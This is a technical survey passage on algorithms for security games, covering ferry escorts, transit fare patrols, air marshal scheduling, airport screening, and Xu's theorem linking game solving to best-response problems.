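Each unit of flow represents a boat, and the total cost is the negative of the weight the boats cover. Because all the capacities are whole numbers, some minimum-cost flow consists of whole units, which give the k routes. Standard algorithms find it in polynomial time. For the grid with 30 points, the network has 62 nodes and 99 edges. In the small example, the minimum-cost flow sends one boat along A, A, A to cover a weight of 7 and the other along C, B, C to cover 12.

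A capacity of 1 keeps two boats from collecting the same reward, but it also forbids them to meet. Xu and colleagues prove that this never makes the best plan worse in their model, as long as there are no more boats than places. For example, the routes A, B, C and C, B, A also cover all 19, but they meet at B. Since the boats are identical, they can swap the rest of their routes there, which gives A, B, A and C, B, C. Only one boat is needed at B, so the first can stay at A instead. The boats then never meet and cover at least as much as before.

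This argument assumes that boats have room to step aside, which they may not if they share a dock or a narrow channel. In that case the modeller can add another edge between the point's "in" and "out" dots, with no cost and no capacity limit. Any number of boats can then pass through the point, but its weight is counted only once.

### The whole game as one linear program

A flow may also be fractional, with half a boat going one way and half the other. Every corner of the region of possible flows is a whole-number flow, so every fractional flow is a weighted average of real patrol plans. The defender can therefore write the zero-sum game as a linear program with one variable per edge, in which a point's coverage is the flow on its rewarded edge. For two boats on the 30-point grid, that takes about 100 variables and needs neither the ellipsoid method nor column generation. The guards can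 always deliver the coverage this program finds, which isn't always true of the program for air marshals from different cities.

With one boat, the defender can sample a route step by step, choosing each move with probability proportional to the flow on it. With several boats, the defender has to sample a plan for all of them together, because boats that choose independently may end up at the same point.

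### The Staten Island ferry

The Staten Island ferries in New York carry 60,000 passengers a day, according to Xu and colleagues, and the US Coast Guard escorts them with small armed boats. The escorts guard against an attacker ramming a ferry with a boat full of explosives, as happened to the warship USS Cole. *Protecting Moving Targets with Multiple Mobile Resources* (Fang, Jiang and Tambe, 2013) describes the system that has scheduled these escorts since April 2013, replacing schedules drawn up by hand.

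The ferries move along a straight line on a fixed timetable, so a target is a ferry at a particular time. A patrol boat protects every ferry within a certain radius. The game is zero-sum, and the value of a successful attack can change as the ferry moves. For one boat, the program has a variable for each move between two places at each time step. The main test case, with 16 time points and 11 places, has at most 1,815 variables, whereas a boat with no speed limit would have 4.6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes.

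Several boats make the program much larger, because two boats near a ferry protect it better than one. In the tests, one boat stopped an attack with probability 0.8 and two always did. Computing the payoff therefore requires the chance that several boats are in range together, so the program needs a variable for every combination of moves by all the boats. With four boats, five places and seven time points, that came to 2.7 million variables, and the computer ran out of memory. Fang and colleagues considered planning the boats one after another, but this can produce a poor plan. If two ferries wait at opposite terminals, for example, each boat can end up choosing a terminal at random. Each ferry then has no escort a quarter of the time, although one boat could guard each ferry.

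The first program, DASS, assumed that attacks happen only at the grid's time points. In the main test, with three ferries and two boats over 30 minutes, it limited the attacker's expected payoff to 3.50 at those points. But an attacker who struck just after the fourth minute could expect 4.99, because the coverage changed between time points.

The final program, CASS, closes this gap. Ferries and boats move at constant speed between time points, so the moments when a boat can enter or leave a ferry's range are known in advance. Between two such moments the coverage is constant and the attacker's payoff changes linearly, so it is highest at one end. One extra constraint per interval is therefore enough. With these constraints, the attacker's best payoff was 3.82.

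Limiting the boats to a grid may lower the defender's payoff, but they can carry out every schedule it produces, and the computed payoff is a real guarantee. That guarantee fails if the model also limits the attacker to a grid. In tests with random ferry values, DASS sometimes did worse than a simple rule the researchers had seen in practice, in which both boats follow one randomly chosen ferry and leave the other two unprotected. CASS did better than both.

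Several schedules limit the attacker's maximum payoff to 3.82, and some of them protect ferries better against attackers who cannot strike at the ideal moment. The researchers moved one point of each route at a time wherever this improved protection, which cut the attacker's average payoff over all ferries and times from 3.40 to 2.88 without raising the maximum. Like the ARMOR and IRIS simulation results, these figures come from the model used to optimise the schedules.

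### Fare inspectors in Los Angeles

Fare evasion can be modeled as a zero-sum game in transit systems without ticket barriers, such as the Los Angeles Metro, where patrols ride the trains to check tickets. *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) schedules these patrols on a grid of stations and times, where each edge is a train ride or a wait at a station.

The main difference from the ferries is that almost any passenger might consider evading the fare, so the model has a follower for each kind of trip. Uncertainty about the attacker's type made the general game NP-hard, but this game avoids that problem because it is zero-sum. On each trip, the operator earns the lower of the ticket price and the expected fine, which a linear program can express with two upper limits. Suppose a ticket costs $1.50 and the fine is $100. Once the chance of inspection on a trip reaches 1.5 per cent, a passenger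 who cares only about money may as well buy a ticket. Further inspections on that trip bring in no more revenue, so additional patrols should go to other trips.

The researchers tested the system on real ridership data and simplified the patrols so that officers could follow them more easily. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department also began trials, which Tambe, Jiang and colleagues describe in *Computational Game Theory for Security*. During the trials, lost travellers stopped the officers to ask for help, and sometimes the officers had to arrest someone. A patrol that misses its train because of such a delay is no longer on its planned path, so the rest of its schedule is useless.

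The researchers responded with Markov decision problems, which are models of step-by-step choices with uncertain results. The solution gives officers a next move for every station and time they might reach, including those they reach only after a delay. The officers carried smartphones that updated their schedules after an interruption. Paths remained the basic unit in later work. In *Fare inspection patrols scheduling in transit systems using a Stackelberg game approach* (2021), the operator randomly draws a collection of paths each day, one for each patrol.

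### Which assumption makes the problem hard

The flow method assumes that boats at different places cannot protect the same target. This assumption fails for ferries when the protection radius is more than half the distance between neighbouring places. Suppose places are 1 km apart, the radius is 0.6 km and a ferry is halfway between two places. Boats at both places protect the ferry, and the network counts it twice because the boats are at different points.

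Xu and colleagues could solve this version exactly in polynomial time only in special cases, such as a fixed number of time points or ferries of equal value. If the ferries have equal value and it takes five boats to protect all of them at all times, two boats can give each ferry a coverage of 2/5 by following two of the five boats' routes, chosen at random. No schedule can do better.

For the general version, they proposed a greedy method that finds the heaviest route for one boat, sets the weights it covers to zero, and repeats this for each remaining boat. The routes cover at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the largest possible weight, but this does not guarantee 63 per cent of the best result in the game. In small tests, column generation with the greedy method usually found an optimal or nearly optimal strategy.

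Behnezhad, Derakhshan and colleagues later solved the general version exactly for places along a line (*A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Spatio-Temporal Security Games*, 2017). The difficulty of the problem therefore doesn't come from overlapping ranges, moving targets or a large number of boats.

In their 2014 paper, Xu and colleagues prove that the best-response problem becomes NP-hard when the boats' acceleration is limited. If a boat is at positions a, b and c at three consecutive time points, its acceleration is |a + c − 2b|, the change in its speed. With a top speed of Δ places per step, this can be as high as 2Δ, when a boat goes from full speed in one direction to full speed in the other. The paper lowers the limit to 2(Δ − 1). The proof translates vertex cover, the NP-hard problem of choosing a few dots in a network so that every line touches at least one of them, into the best-response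 problem. Xu later showed that solving the game is also NP-hard.

The acceleration limit breaks both parts of the flow argument. Suppose the top speed is 2, so the acceleration limit is also 2. One boat goes through positions 0, 2 and 4 while another goes through 4, 2 and 0. Without the limit, they could exchange routes where they meet. With the limit, they can't, because the first boat would have to go through 0, 2 and 0, which requires an acceleration of 4. The crossing may therefore be unavoidable.

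The network also doesn't record how fast a boat was going when it reached a dot, so every boat there can take any edge leaving that dot. Drawing a separate dot for each combination of place, time and speed fixes this for a single boat. But two boats that arrive at the same place and time at different speeds are then at different dots, and the reward is counted twice. Sending both through one shared edge would prevent the double counting, but the network would then no longer record their speeds.

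The effect of a patrol boat's limited acceleration depends on the time step. If time points are ten minutes apart, the boat can reach full speed or turn around in a small part of one step, so ignoring acceleration does little harm. If they are ten seconds apart, the limit may rule out many moves.

### What n counts

When every grid point is a target, n is the number of places times the number of time points. The modeller chooses both, so n depends on the grid as well as on the harbour. The table shows the first example with the spacing between places and between times halved, then halved again. The boats' speed stays the same, so they still move at most one place per step.

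| Places × times | Points (n) | Routes for one boat | Pairs of routes | Edges in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 30 | 8,119 | 3.3 × 10⁷ | 99 |
| 5 × 19 | 95 | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | 339 |
| 9 × 37 | 333 | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 6.6 × 10³⁴ | 1,251 |

Each halving multiplies n by a little over three here, and by close to four on large grids, so an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs up to 64 times as many. Its running time is polynomial in n, but n can be exponential in the length of the problem's description. A modeller can describe a line with a million places by writing 1,000,000, which takes seven digits, and each extra digit makes the grid ten times larger.

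Behnezhad and colleagues therefore measure the input by the number of ferries, the number of time points and the digits needed to write down the number of places. Their algorithm's running time grows no faster than a power of the number of those digits. For each time point, the method marks the ends of the stretch from which a boat can protect each ferry. It then copies every mark to earlier time points, shifted by the distance a boat can travel in between. Positions between two neighbouring marks are interchangeable because a boat at any of them protects the same ferries and can reach the same stretches at the next time point. With T time points and A ferries, the number of stretches grows at most in proportion to T³A, regardless of how fine the grid is.

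With 16 time points and 3 ferries, T³A is 12,288, while the ferry tests used 11 places at each time. The result shows what is possible in principle, but at that size the plain grid is smaller than the bound.

The algorithm still needs a time grid, and greater accuracy requires a finer one. In *Computing Optimal Mixed Strategies for Security Games with Dynamic Payoffs*, Yin, Xu and colleagues study fixed sites whose value changes during the day, such as museums and bar streets. If no site's value changes by more than ε within a time step, and every journey takes a whole number of steps, the defender loses at most ε by moving guards only at the grid's time points. For example, if values change by at most 2 a minute, an error of 10 allows steps of five minutes, while an error of 1 needs steps of 30 seconds. Each further digit of accuracy takes ten times as many time points, so the algorithm's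 running time is polynomial in 1/ε but not in the number of digits.

The ferry tests show the same trade-off. Fang and colleagues compared a grid of 3 places and 4 time points with one of 5 places and 7 time points. Every route on the coarse grid is also possible on the finer one, so the finer grid cannot be worse for the defender. With one boat, it lowered the attacker's average best payoff from 4.81 to 4.13. But with four boats, only the coarse grid fit in memory.

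## Air marshals and passenger screening at real size: what solvers achieve

The Federal Air Marshal Service needs schedules every day, although computing optimal ones is NP-hard. Researchers have built exact solvers, which may take exponential time on some games, and approximate solvers, which finish quickly but can fall short of the best payoff. Their tests show how large a game each kind can handle, and that the number of targets only weakly predicts how long a hard game takes to solve.

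### ASPEN

IRIS first used ERASER-C, which is unreliable for tours that form odd cycles and for the longer tours common on domestic routes. In 2010, *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* introduced ASPEN (Accelerated SPars ENgine), an exact solver for tours of any shape. Jain, An and Tambe report in *Security Games Applied to Real-World* that IRIS later used ASPEN.

In the paper's odd-cycle example, five flights form a ring, and each of three marshals can fly any two neighbouring flights. A marshal who works must fly both flights, and no flight may carry two marshals, so only two marshals can work on any day. The best lottery over schedules covers each flight with probability 0.8, but ERASER-C calculates a coverage of 1. If the defender gets 1 for a covered flight and −5 for an uncovered one, ERASER-C calculates a payoff of 1, while the best lottery yields −0.2.

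ASPEN uses **branch and price**, which combines column generation with a search that skips unpromising cases. Each case is a target that the attacker might choose, and ASPEN tries to avoid solving a linear program for every one.

The ASPEN solver begins with a simplified game, ORIGAMI-S, in which marshals can spread their coverage over flights almost freely. Total coverage can be as large as the number of marshals times the number of flights in the longest tour. Real schedules can't cover more than this, so the simplified game gives an upper limit on the defender's payoff for each attacked target. It also rules out some targets that no real schedule could make the attacker choose.

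ASPEN then takes the target with the highest limit and solves its real program. Suppose the limits for three flights are 4, 3 and 1, and the program for the first flight gives 3.2. The other two can't reach 3.2, so ASPEN stops after one program instead of three.

Each program still has a variable for every allocation, so ASPEN solves it by column generation. The best-response step is a flow problem in which every tour has its own path from a start node to an end node, and each marshal on a tour is one unit of flow along that path. An extra path carries idle marshals. A flight can appear on many paths, so ASPEN adds a constraint for each flight that limits the total flow through its copies to 1.

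These added constraints distinguish marshals from the patrol boats of the previous section. The boats' network always has a minimum-cost flow made up of whole boats. In the ring of five flights, however, half a marshal on each of the five tours satisfies every constraint, so the solver must require whole numbers. This makes the step an integer program, which can take exponential time to solve.

With 100 flights, tours of three flights and 10 marshals, there can be 100,000 tours and about 2.8 × 10⁴³ ways to allocate the marshals. The largest tests had 200 flights and mostly 1,000 tours, which allows up to 2.6 × 10²³ allocations for 10 marshals. The table shows how many allocations ASPEN generated on average.

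| Marshals | 3 flights per tour | 4 flights per tour | 5 flights per tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 456 | 518 | 658 |
| 10 | 510 | 733 | 941 |
| 15 | 649 | 920 | 1,092 |
| 20 | 937 | 1,114 | 1,124 |

ASPEN's running time depended on how many allocations it generated. Going from 10 to 20 marshals raises the upper limit on the number of allocations from 2.6 × 10²³ to 3.4 × 10⁴¹, but with five flights per tour, ASPEN generated only a fifth more allocations and its running time hardly changed. The games were still slow to solve, and the paper's charts run to 8,000 seconds for games with 1,000 tours and to 25,000 seconds, almost seven hours, for games with up to 2,000.

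On round trips, where ERASER-C is also correct, ASPEN was up to six times faster, counting the time needed to turn ERASER-C's coverage into schedules. Much of ASPEN's speed came from the upper bounds that ORIGAMI-S computes. In games with 200 flights and 600 tours, ASPEN generated between 126 and 327 allocations, while ordinary branch and price generated between 1,393 and 1,976 within a 30-minute limit.

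### The deployment-to-saturation ratio

ASPEN's running time depends on the numbers of flights, tours and marshals and on the length of the tours. Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe (2012), in *The Deployment-to-Saturation Ratio in Security Games*, looked for a single number that would predict which games are hard. The ratio of guards to targets did not work, because difficulty peaked at different values of that ratio in different kinds of game.

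The measure that worked was the deployment-to-saturation ratio, which is the number of guards the defender has divided by the number beyond which extra guards add nothing. If an agency has 20 marshals and can use at most 40, the ratio is 0.5. For patrols that must return within a time limit, the ratio is the permitted tour length divided by the length needed to visit every target.

The experiments used eight algorithms and three kinds of game: guards who can stand anywhere, marshals on tours, and patrols with a limited tour length. Each result was an average over 100 random games. On every curve, the games were easy to solve at both ends and hardest in the middle. The peak always fell at the possible value closest to 0.5, which was between 0.48 and 0.54.

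| Game | Targets | Hardest ratio | Solver | Time at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards anywhere, every allocation listed | 15 | 0.53 | Multiple-LPs | 27.9 s |
| Guards anywhere, compact model | 75 | 0.49 | ERASER | 1.8 s |
| Marshals, 2 flights per tour | 100 | 0.50 | ASPEN | 6.4 s |
| Marshals, 4 flights per tour | 100 | 0.50 | ASPEN | 28.9 s |
| One patrol, one attacker | 8 | 0.50 | branch and price | 2.0 s |
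| One patrol, an attacker at each target | 8 | 0.50 | branch and price | 108.2 s |

The number of targets predicts these times badly. A game with 8 targets took 17 times as long as one with 100. The two patrol games have the same number of targets, but in the slower one a separate attacker at each target decides whether to strike, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations of decisions. In the marshal games, lengthening the tours from two flights to four more than quadrupled the peak.

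Part of the pattern is easy to explain. With 15 targets, there are 6,435 ways to place 8 guards but only 15 ways to place one or 14, so a solver that lists every allocation has most to do in the middle. This can't be the whole reason, since ERASER's program has the same size for any number of guards and its running time peaks in the middle too. (These games have two types of attacker. With one type, ERASER's problem is polynomial.)

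Jain and colleagues describe saturation as the number of officers who can cover every target, but they report it at 40 marshals for 100 flights and tours of two, and 40 such tours cover only 80 flights. This is probably because no two marshals may share a flight, so at some point no further tour fits. Finding the saturation point can also be as hard as solving the game, since deciding whether q marshals on tours of three can cover 3q flights is the exact 3-cover problem from the hardness proof. An agency may therefore be unable to work out its deployment-to-saturation ratio before it runs a solver.

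The researchers also compare the peak with a known effect in 3-SAT. Random formulas are hardest to solve at about 4.26 clauses per variable, where the share that can be satisfied also falls abruptly. For security games, they take the median of the best payoffs at ratio 0.5 and measure the share of games at other ratios that can reach it. This share rises from near 0 to near 1 as the ratio passes 0.5. The position of the rise doesn't support the comparison, because half the games at 0.5 reach their own median by definition, and a payoff taken from another ratio would move the rise there. The rise does get steeper as the number of targets increases from 50 to 100 to 150, which is a real finding but doesn't explain why solvers are slowest at 0.5.

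The middle of the range is also where a solver helps agencies most. A simple alternative is to rank targets by their value to the attacker and spread k guards evenly over the top 2k. With 50 targets and payoffs between −10 and 10, ERASER outperformed this rule by 5.07 at ratio 0.5 and by 0.21 at ratio 1. An agency with guards for nearly every target hardly needs a solver, and one with very few guards can't do much under any plan.

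Many published speed tests used easy games. One solver for several attacker types was compared with other solvers only at ratios between 0.10 and 0.20. The ERASER test with 3,000 targets and 25 guards has the same problem, since its ratio is 0.008. ORIGAMI avoids this problem because its n² limit on running time holds for every game.

A polynomial bound in n limits how fast running time can grow, whatever the payoffs and the number of guards. The ratio describes how difficulty varies among random games of the same size, which helps in choosing test games and guessing which agencies will wait longest for a solution. But the evidence comes from payoffs drawn at random, and the values of real flights vary less randomly.

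### Screening passengers with several tools

At an airport checkpoint, the defender has to check everyone, and the attacker is one passenger among thousands. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) presents a model of this problem developed with the US Transportation Security Administration, which then screened about 800 million passengers a year. The agency was planning to adjust each passenger's screening to their risk level, based on information such as flight history, and to the flight's value to terrorists.

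In the model, passengers with the same risk level and the same flight form a group, and each group is a target. The defender has several kinds of machine, such as X-ray machines and metal detectors, and each can check a limited number of people per hour. Machines work in teams, and each team has a known chance of detecting each method of attack. The attacker chooses a flight, an hour and a method, but can't choose a risk level.

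Coverage becomes the chance of detection. If a group has N passengers, n_j of them go to team j, and that team catches a given weapon with probability E_j, the chance of catching it is

Σ E_j · n_j / N.

Suppose half of a group goes through a metal detector and an X-ray, which together catch a weapon 80 per cent of the time, and the other half goes through the metal detector alone, which catches it 30 per cent of the time. An attacker in this group has a 55 per cent chance of being caught.

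Brown and colleagues' small example has three groups of three passengers and two machines that can each check six people. Checking every passenger once uses nine of the twelve checks, so at most three passengers can go through both machines. In one fractional plan, an average of 3 passengers go through the first machine only, 2.8 through both and 3.2 through the second only.

The defender needs a lottery over whole-number plans with these averages, but one may not exist. A 2013 theorem by Eric Budish and others guarantees one if the constraints split into two families, and any two constraints in the same family either share no entries or are nested. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem is the case where one family is the rows of a table and the other is the columns. The limits on the two machines break the condition, because both count the passengers who use both machines and neither contains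 the other.

Brown and colleagues fix this by splitting a machine's capacity. If the first machine reserves three of its six places for passengers who use it alone and three for those who use both machines, the new limits are nested. The plan still fits, because the two groups average 3 and 2.8 passengers. The plan would not fit if the second machine were split instead, because its groups average 2.8 and 3.2 passengers and no two whole numbers that add up to 6 leave room for both.

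The Marginal Guided Algorithm (MGA) uses the fractional solution to choose the splits. If no split fits, it tries the two nearest ones and combines the results. The coverage it returns can always be carried out, and is optimal if every split fits. In tests on 30 random games per setting, MGA matched the upper bound from the fractional program even when some splits did not fit.

Column generation was slower and achieved lower payoffs. The researchers stopped it after 1,000 rounds, often before it had found the optimum, so the lack of a good upper bound on the number of rounds it needs matters in practice here.

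### Independent sets inside a checkpoint

Brown and colleagues proved that the screening problem is NP-hard. In *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017), Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues gave a later proof, which shows that a well-known hard problem, finding the largest independent set in a network, is a special case of the screening problem. An **independent set** is a collection of dots in the network with no line between any two of them.

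Given a network with V dots, each with at least one line, the proof builds a checkpoint for a single group of V + 1 passengers. Each dot becomes a team that always catches the attacker if it checks them. Each line becomes a machine that can check one passenger and is used by the teams for the two dots it joins. No team can therefore check more than one passenger, and two teams that share a machine can't both check one. One more team can check all the remaining passengers but never catches the attacker.

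In a whole-number plan, the teams that check someone form an independent set, so the best chance of detection is the size of the largest independent set divided by V + 1. With five vertices in a ring, the largest set has two vertices, so the best chance is 2/6. The fractional program sends half a passenger to each of the five teams and gives 2.5/6.

This game has only one target, so a running time polynomial in the number of targets but exponential in everything else would be useless. The measure of efficiency must also count the teams and machines. If the number of teams is small and fixed, the best-response problem can be solved in time polynomial in the number of passengers. The defender can try every way of dividing the total number of passengers among the teams and, for each division, solve a flow problem to assign individual passengers. The exponent grows with the number of teams, so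 this method is impractical with 20 teams.

Approximating the largest independent set is also hard, so unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a payoff within even a logarithmic factor of the best possible for every screening game. Sinha and colleagues prove the same result for air marshal games.

### Rounding a plan that can't be carried out

In 2017, exact solvers were too slow for the problems agencies faced. MGA, the best solver for passenger screening, could handle 110 flights an hour, but 220 could depart from Atlanta in that time. ASPEN, a solver for scheduling air marshals, could handle 200 flights, while an average of 3,500 international flights left the United States each day. The company that managed the air marshals' software told researchers that it treated the game as zero-sum to save time, but solving it still took hours.

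Sinha and colleagues describe both problems with one model, the adversarial randomized allocation game. The defender fills a table with whole numbers. For marshals, the rows are marshals, the columns are tours, and a 1 means that the marshal flies the tour. For screening, the rows are teams, the columns are groups of passengers, and each entry is a number of people. Each rule limits the sum of some set of entries. For example, the entries for all tours containing a given flight might have to add up to at most 1. The coverage of a target is a weighted sum of entries.

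Their method first solves the program with fractions allowed, which takes little time and gives an upper limit on the true payoff. It then draws a whole-number table from the fractional one, using the same evenly spaced marks on a line that turned coverage probabilities into checkpoints. Suppose a plan sends 1.5 passengers of a group to the X-ray and 0.5 to the metal detector. The draw sends 2 and 0 half the time and 1 and 1 the other half, so the averages match the plan and the total is always 2.

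Each group or marshal has a separate draw, so the combined table can break the remaining rules. The last step repairs it:

- **Screening.** If a machine has too many passengers, the method moves some of them, starting with the largest group, because one passenger out of 15 changes the chance of detection less than one out of three. It then finds these passengers another team with spare capacity. Occasionally there is none, and the method draws again.
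- **Marshals.** If two marshals land on the same flight, the method cancels a tour, preferring one whose flights all have too many marshals. If there is no such tour, it cancels one at random. The marshal who loses a tour stays at home.

Repairing the marshals' schedules can only remove coverage, and the guarantee limits how much. Let C be the largest number of other flights that share a tour with any one flight. With k marshals, every flight keeps at least 1/(2^C · k) of its coverage in the fractional plan. If each flight belongs to a single round trip, C is 1, and with 10 marshals every flight keeps at least 5 per cent. The tests used 1,000 tours of five flights each. If those tours were drawn at random from 300 flights, a typical flight would share tours with about 60 others. The guarantee would then be below one part in 10¹⁹, which is too small to be useful in practice.

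For screening, the payoff is guaranteed to be within a factor c of the best if the repair always succeeds and never cuts any group's chance of detection by more than a factor c. Assuming this is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion, so the case for the method rests on experiments, in which Sinha and colleagues averaged each result over 30 random zero-sum games.

| | Screening | Air marshals |
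|---|---|---|
| Exact solver reaches the 60-minute limit | 110 flights an hour (MGA) | 700 flights (column generation) |
| Largest size for the rounding method | 280 flights an hour, under 25 s | 3,500 flights, under 5 s |
| Loss of payoff | at most 1.49% | 19% at 300 flights, 5% at 900 |

The screening result is more convincing than the air marshal result. With six risk levels, 110 flights make 660 passenger groups, and the rounding method took about 10 seconds on a problem that took MGA an hour. Rounding also changes a screening plan less than a marshal schedule, because the number of passengers being rounded is often large enough that going from 4.5 to 5 matters little, whereas half a marshal has to become one or none.

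The marshal tests are further from the real problem because they had only 10 marshals, while public estimates put the number who fly each day in the thousands. Ten marshals on tours of five flights can cover at most 50 flights, so the deployment-to-saturation ratio was roughly 0.2 at 300 flights and 0.06 at 900. This lower ratio probably explains why losses fell from 19 to 5 per cent. With random tours, one draw would produce about four clashing pairs of marshals at 300 flights and about one at 900. An agency with a ratio near 0.5 should expect many more repairs and larger losses.

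The percentages also make the method look better than it is if they are shares of the total payoff. The defender's payoff was between −10 and −2 for an attack on an uncovered flight and −1 for an attack on a covered one. Even if the 10 marshals could spread their coverage freely over 900 flights, they would raise the guaranteed payoff only from −10 to about −7.6. A 5 per cent loss is then about 0.4, or a sixth of the most the marshals could add.

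### Benchmarks and solvers since 2025

The times above are dated and were measured on computers with at most 8 gigabytes of memory. Newer work has focused more on making the games realistic than on handling more flights, so the problem sizes from 2017 are still the natural comparison for marshals and screening.

*GUARD* (2025) is a software framework that builds security games from public data on animal movements, population and maps. The games model the protection of wildlife or infrastructure. Users can generate a game as a full table or in a shorter form based on schedules, solve it with built-in Nash and Stackelberg solvers, or export it to other game-theory software. Instead of relying on random payoffs, researchers can test a solver on payoffs that follow a real landscape, where valuable targets may lie close together.

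Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies players who dislike uncertainty about conditions such as weather or prices. The attacker can sometimes do better by randomizing over targets than by attacking any one of them, so solving one program per target no longer works. Finding even an approximate solution is NP-hard. Sinha compared an exact formulation with a method that improves the defender's strategy in small steps, allowing an hour for each game. The two gave similar payoffs on small and medium games, and neither was consistently better on the largest. On data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more places, and the best patrols shifted in response.

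## Solving the game is as hard as finding the defender's best allocation

In every case so far, the game has been about as hard as its best-response problem. Airport police can solve that problem by sorting the targets, and the Coast Guard by finding a minimum-cost flow through a network. For air marshals on tours of three flights, and for passengers who need several screening machines, the best-response problem is NP-hard, and so is the game. Xu proved in 2016 that an algorithm can solve every zero-sum game over E in time polynomial in n if and only if some algorithm can solve the best-response problem over E in time polynomial in n.

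The theorem fixes E and lets the payoffs vary freely. Here E is a rule that applies to games of every size, such as "any k of the n targets", because running time can't grow with size in a single game.

One half of the theorem follows from the ellipsoid method, which can solve the game using only a best-response algorithm. For the other half, Xu proves that any fast method that solves the game for all payoffs can be turned into a fast best-response algorithm. This half is more surprising because solving a zero-sum game seems like a narrower task. It only requires making the defender's worst target as good as possible, whereas a best-response algorithm must find the heaviest allocation for any weights. Researchers had also tried to solve security games without going through best responses, for example with the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem.

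### A game that tests a coverage vector

The proof uses the game solver to test whether a coverage vector is implementable, and then uses that test to find the heaviest allocation.

Xu first enlarges E by adding every subset of every allocation, even subsets the guards could not carry out. For a marshal on a round trip, this adds the outbound flight alone. The guard who must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3 shows why this is necessary. That guard can deliver (0.5, 1, 0.5) but not (0.5, 0, 0.5). The value of a game would be the same if the guard could deliver both, because extra coverage of target 2 never hurts the defender. In the enlarged family, both vectors are possible.

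Adding the subsets does not affect the best-response problem, because weights are never negative and so a subset never weighs more than the full allocation. The **relaxed polytope** is the set of coverage vectors that lotteries over the enlarged family produce. A vector belongs to it exactly when some implementable vector covers every target at least as much. For instance, to lower target 1's coverage from 0.5 to 0.2, the defender drops target 1 with probability 0.6 whenever the lottery picks an allocation that contains it.

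To test a vector x, Xu builds a zero-sum game over E with these payoffs for the defender:

if x_i > 0: c_i = 0 and r_i = 1/x_i
if x_i = 0: c_i = 1 and r_i = 2.

If the coverage were exactly x, the defender would get a payoff of 1 at every target. The claim is that the value of this game is at least 1 if and only if x is in the relaxed polytope.

Suppose the value is at least 1. The defender's optimal coverage then gives a payoff of at least 1 at every target, and since payoffs rise with coverage, it covers each target at least as much as x does. So x is in the relaxed polytope. Conversely, suppose x is in the relaxed polytope. Then some lottery over the enlarged family produces x, and the defender can replace each subset in that lottery with a full allocation that contains it. This never lowers coverage, so the defender's payoff is still at least 1 at every target.

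The test can be worked by hand for four targets and two guards who can stand anywhere, with x = (0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1):

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage to test | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Defender, covered (r) | 1.11 | 1.11 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Defender, uncovered (c) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defender's optimal coverage | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Defender's expected payoff | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

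To get the same payoff v at every target, the defender needs coverage of v times x. The entries of x sum to 2.2 and there are two guards, so v = 2/2.2, or about 0.91. No strategy does better, because raising all four payoffs would take more than two guards. The value of the game is therefore below 1, which means that two guards cannot provide the coverage x. When every entry of x is positive, the value is also the largest factor by which x can be multiplied without leaving the relaxed polytope, so here the guards can deliver at most 91 per cent of the coverage in x.

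Adding up the entries is enough to reject this vector, but the test is more useful when no short list of rules describes E. For the two marshals from different cities, the compact program's solution had a marshal on all four flights all the time. The test game for (1, 1, 1, 1) has payoff 1 for a covered flight and 0 for an uncovered one. Its value would be 1 if that coverage were possible, but it is 0.75.

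### From the test to the heaviest allocation

Xu's proof directly uses Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver's result that a polynomial-time membership test and one known point of a polytope are enough to maximise any weighted sum over it in polynomial time. In the relaxed polytope, the vector of all zeros can serve as the known point.

The step is easier to follow if the game solver also returns the attacker's strategy. In the example above, the attacker hits the targets with probabilities of about 0.41, 0.41, 0.14 and 0.05. Multiplying each by the difference between r and c gives every target a weight of 1/2.2. Any pair of targets then weighs 2/2.2, but x weighs 2.2/2.2 = 1. In other words, the inequality

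x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 ≤ 2

holds for every allocation and fails for x. The solution of the test game thus contains the rule that x breaks, even though nobody supplied that rule. The same calculation works for any E and any x that fails the test, because the attacker's optimal strategy holds every allocation to the value of the game, while x would earn 1 against it. This is exactly the separation step that the ellipsoid method needs. The method can therefore find the heaviest set in the enlarged family by solving polynomially many zero-sum games.

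That set might still be a subset that the guards cannot carry out. For example, if the guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3, and the weights are 4, 0 and 3, then target 1 alone weighs as much as targets 1 and 2 together. Xu ensures that the heaviest set is always a real allocation by adding a tiny amount to every weight. If the weights are whole numbers, 1/(2n) is small enough, because it changes any total by at most a half, while unequal totals differ by at least 1. In the example, this adds 1/6 to each weight, so targets 1 and 2 together weigh 4⅓ and target 1 alone weighs 4⅙.

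The theorem shortens hardness proofs because a researcher need only study the best-response problem. In one game that Xu cites, guards stand at the nodes of a network and also protect neighbouring nodes. Its best-response problem is a version of dominating set, a standard NP-hard problem. Earlier work had proved the Stackelberg version of this game hard, and the theorem implies that the zero-sum version is hard too.

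### An easy game with a hard best response

A single game can be easy to solve even if its best-response problem is NP-hard, and Xu gives an example. The targets are the lines of a network in which a line joins every pair of dots. Each guard stands at a dot and protects all the lines that meet there. The defender gets 1 if the attacked line has a guard at one or both ends and 0 otherwise, and the attacker tries to minimize this payoff.

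With six dots there are 15 lines, and two guards always protect nine of them. If the defender picks two dots at random, each line is protected with probability 9/15, or 0.6. If the attacker picks a line at random, no placement of the guards protects it with probability above 0.6. Both strategies are therefore optimal. The same argument solves the game with 50 dots and 10 guards, which has about 10¹⁰ allocations.

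The best-response problem is hard because the attacker's weights can differ from line to line. For any smaller network on the same dots, the weights can be 1 on its lines and 0 on all other lines. The guards can then collect all the weight only if they stand on dots that touch every line of the smaller network. Deciding whether they can is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

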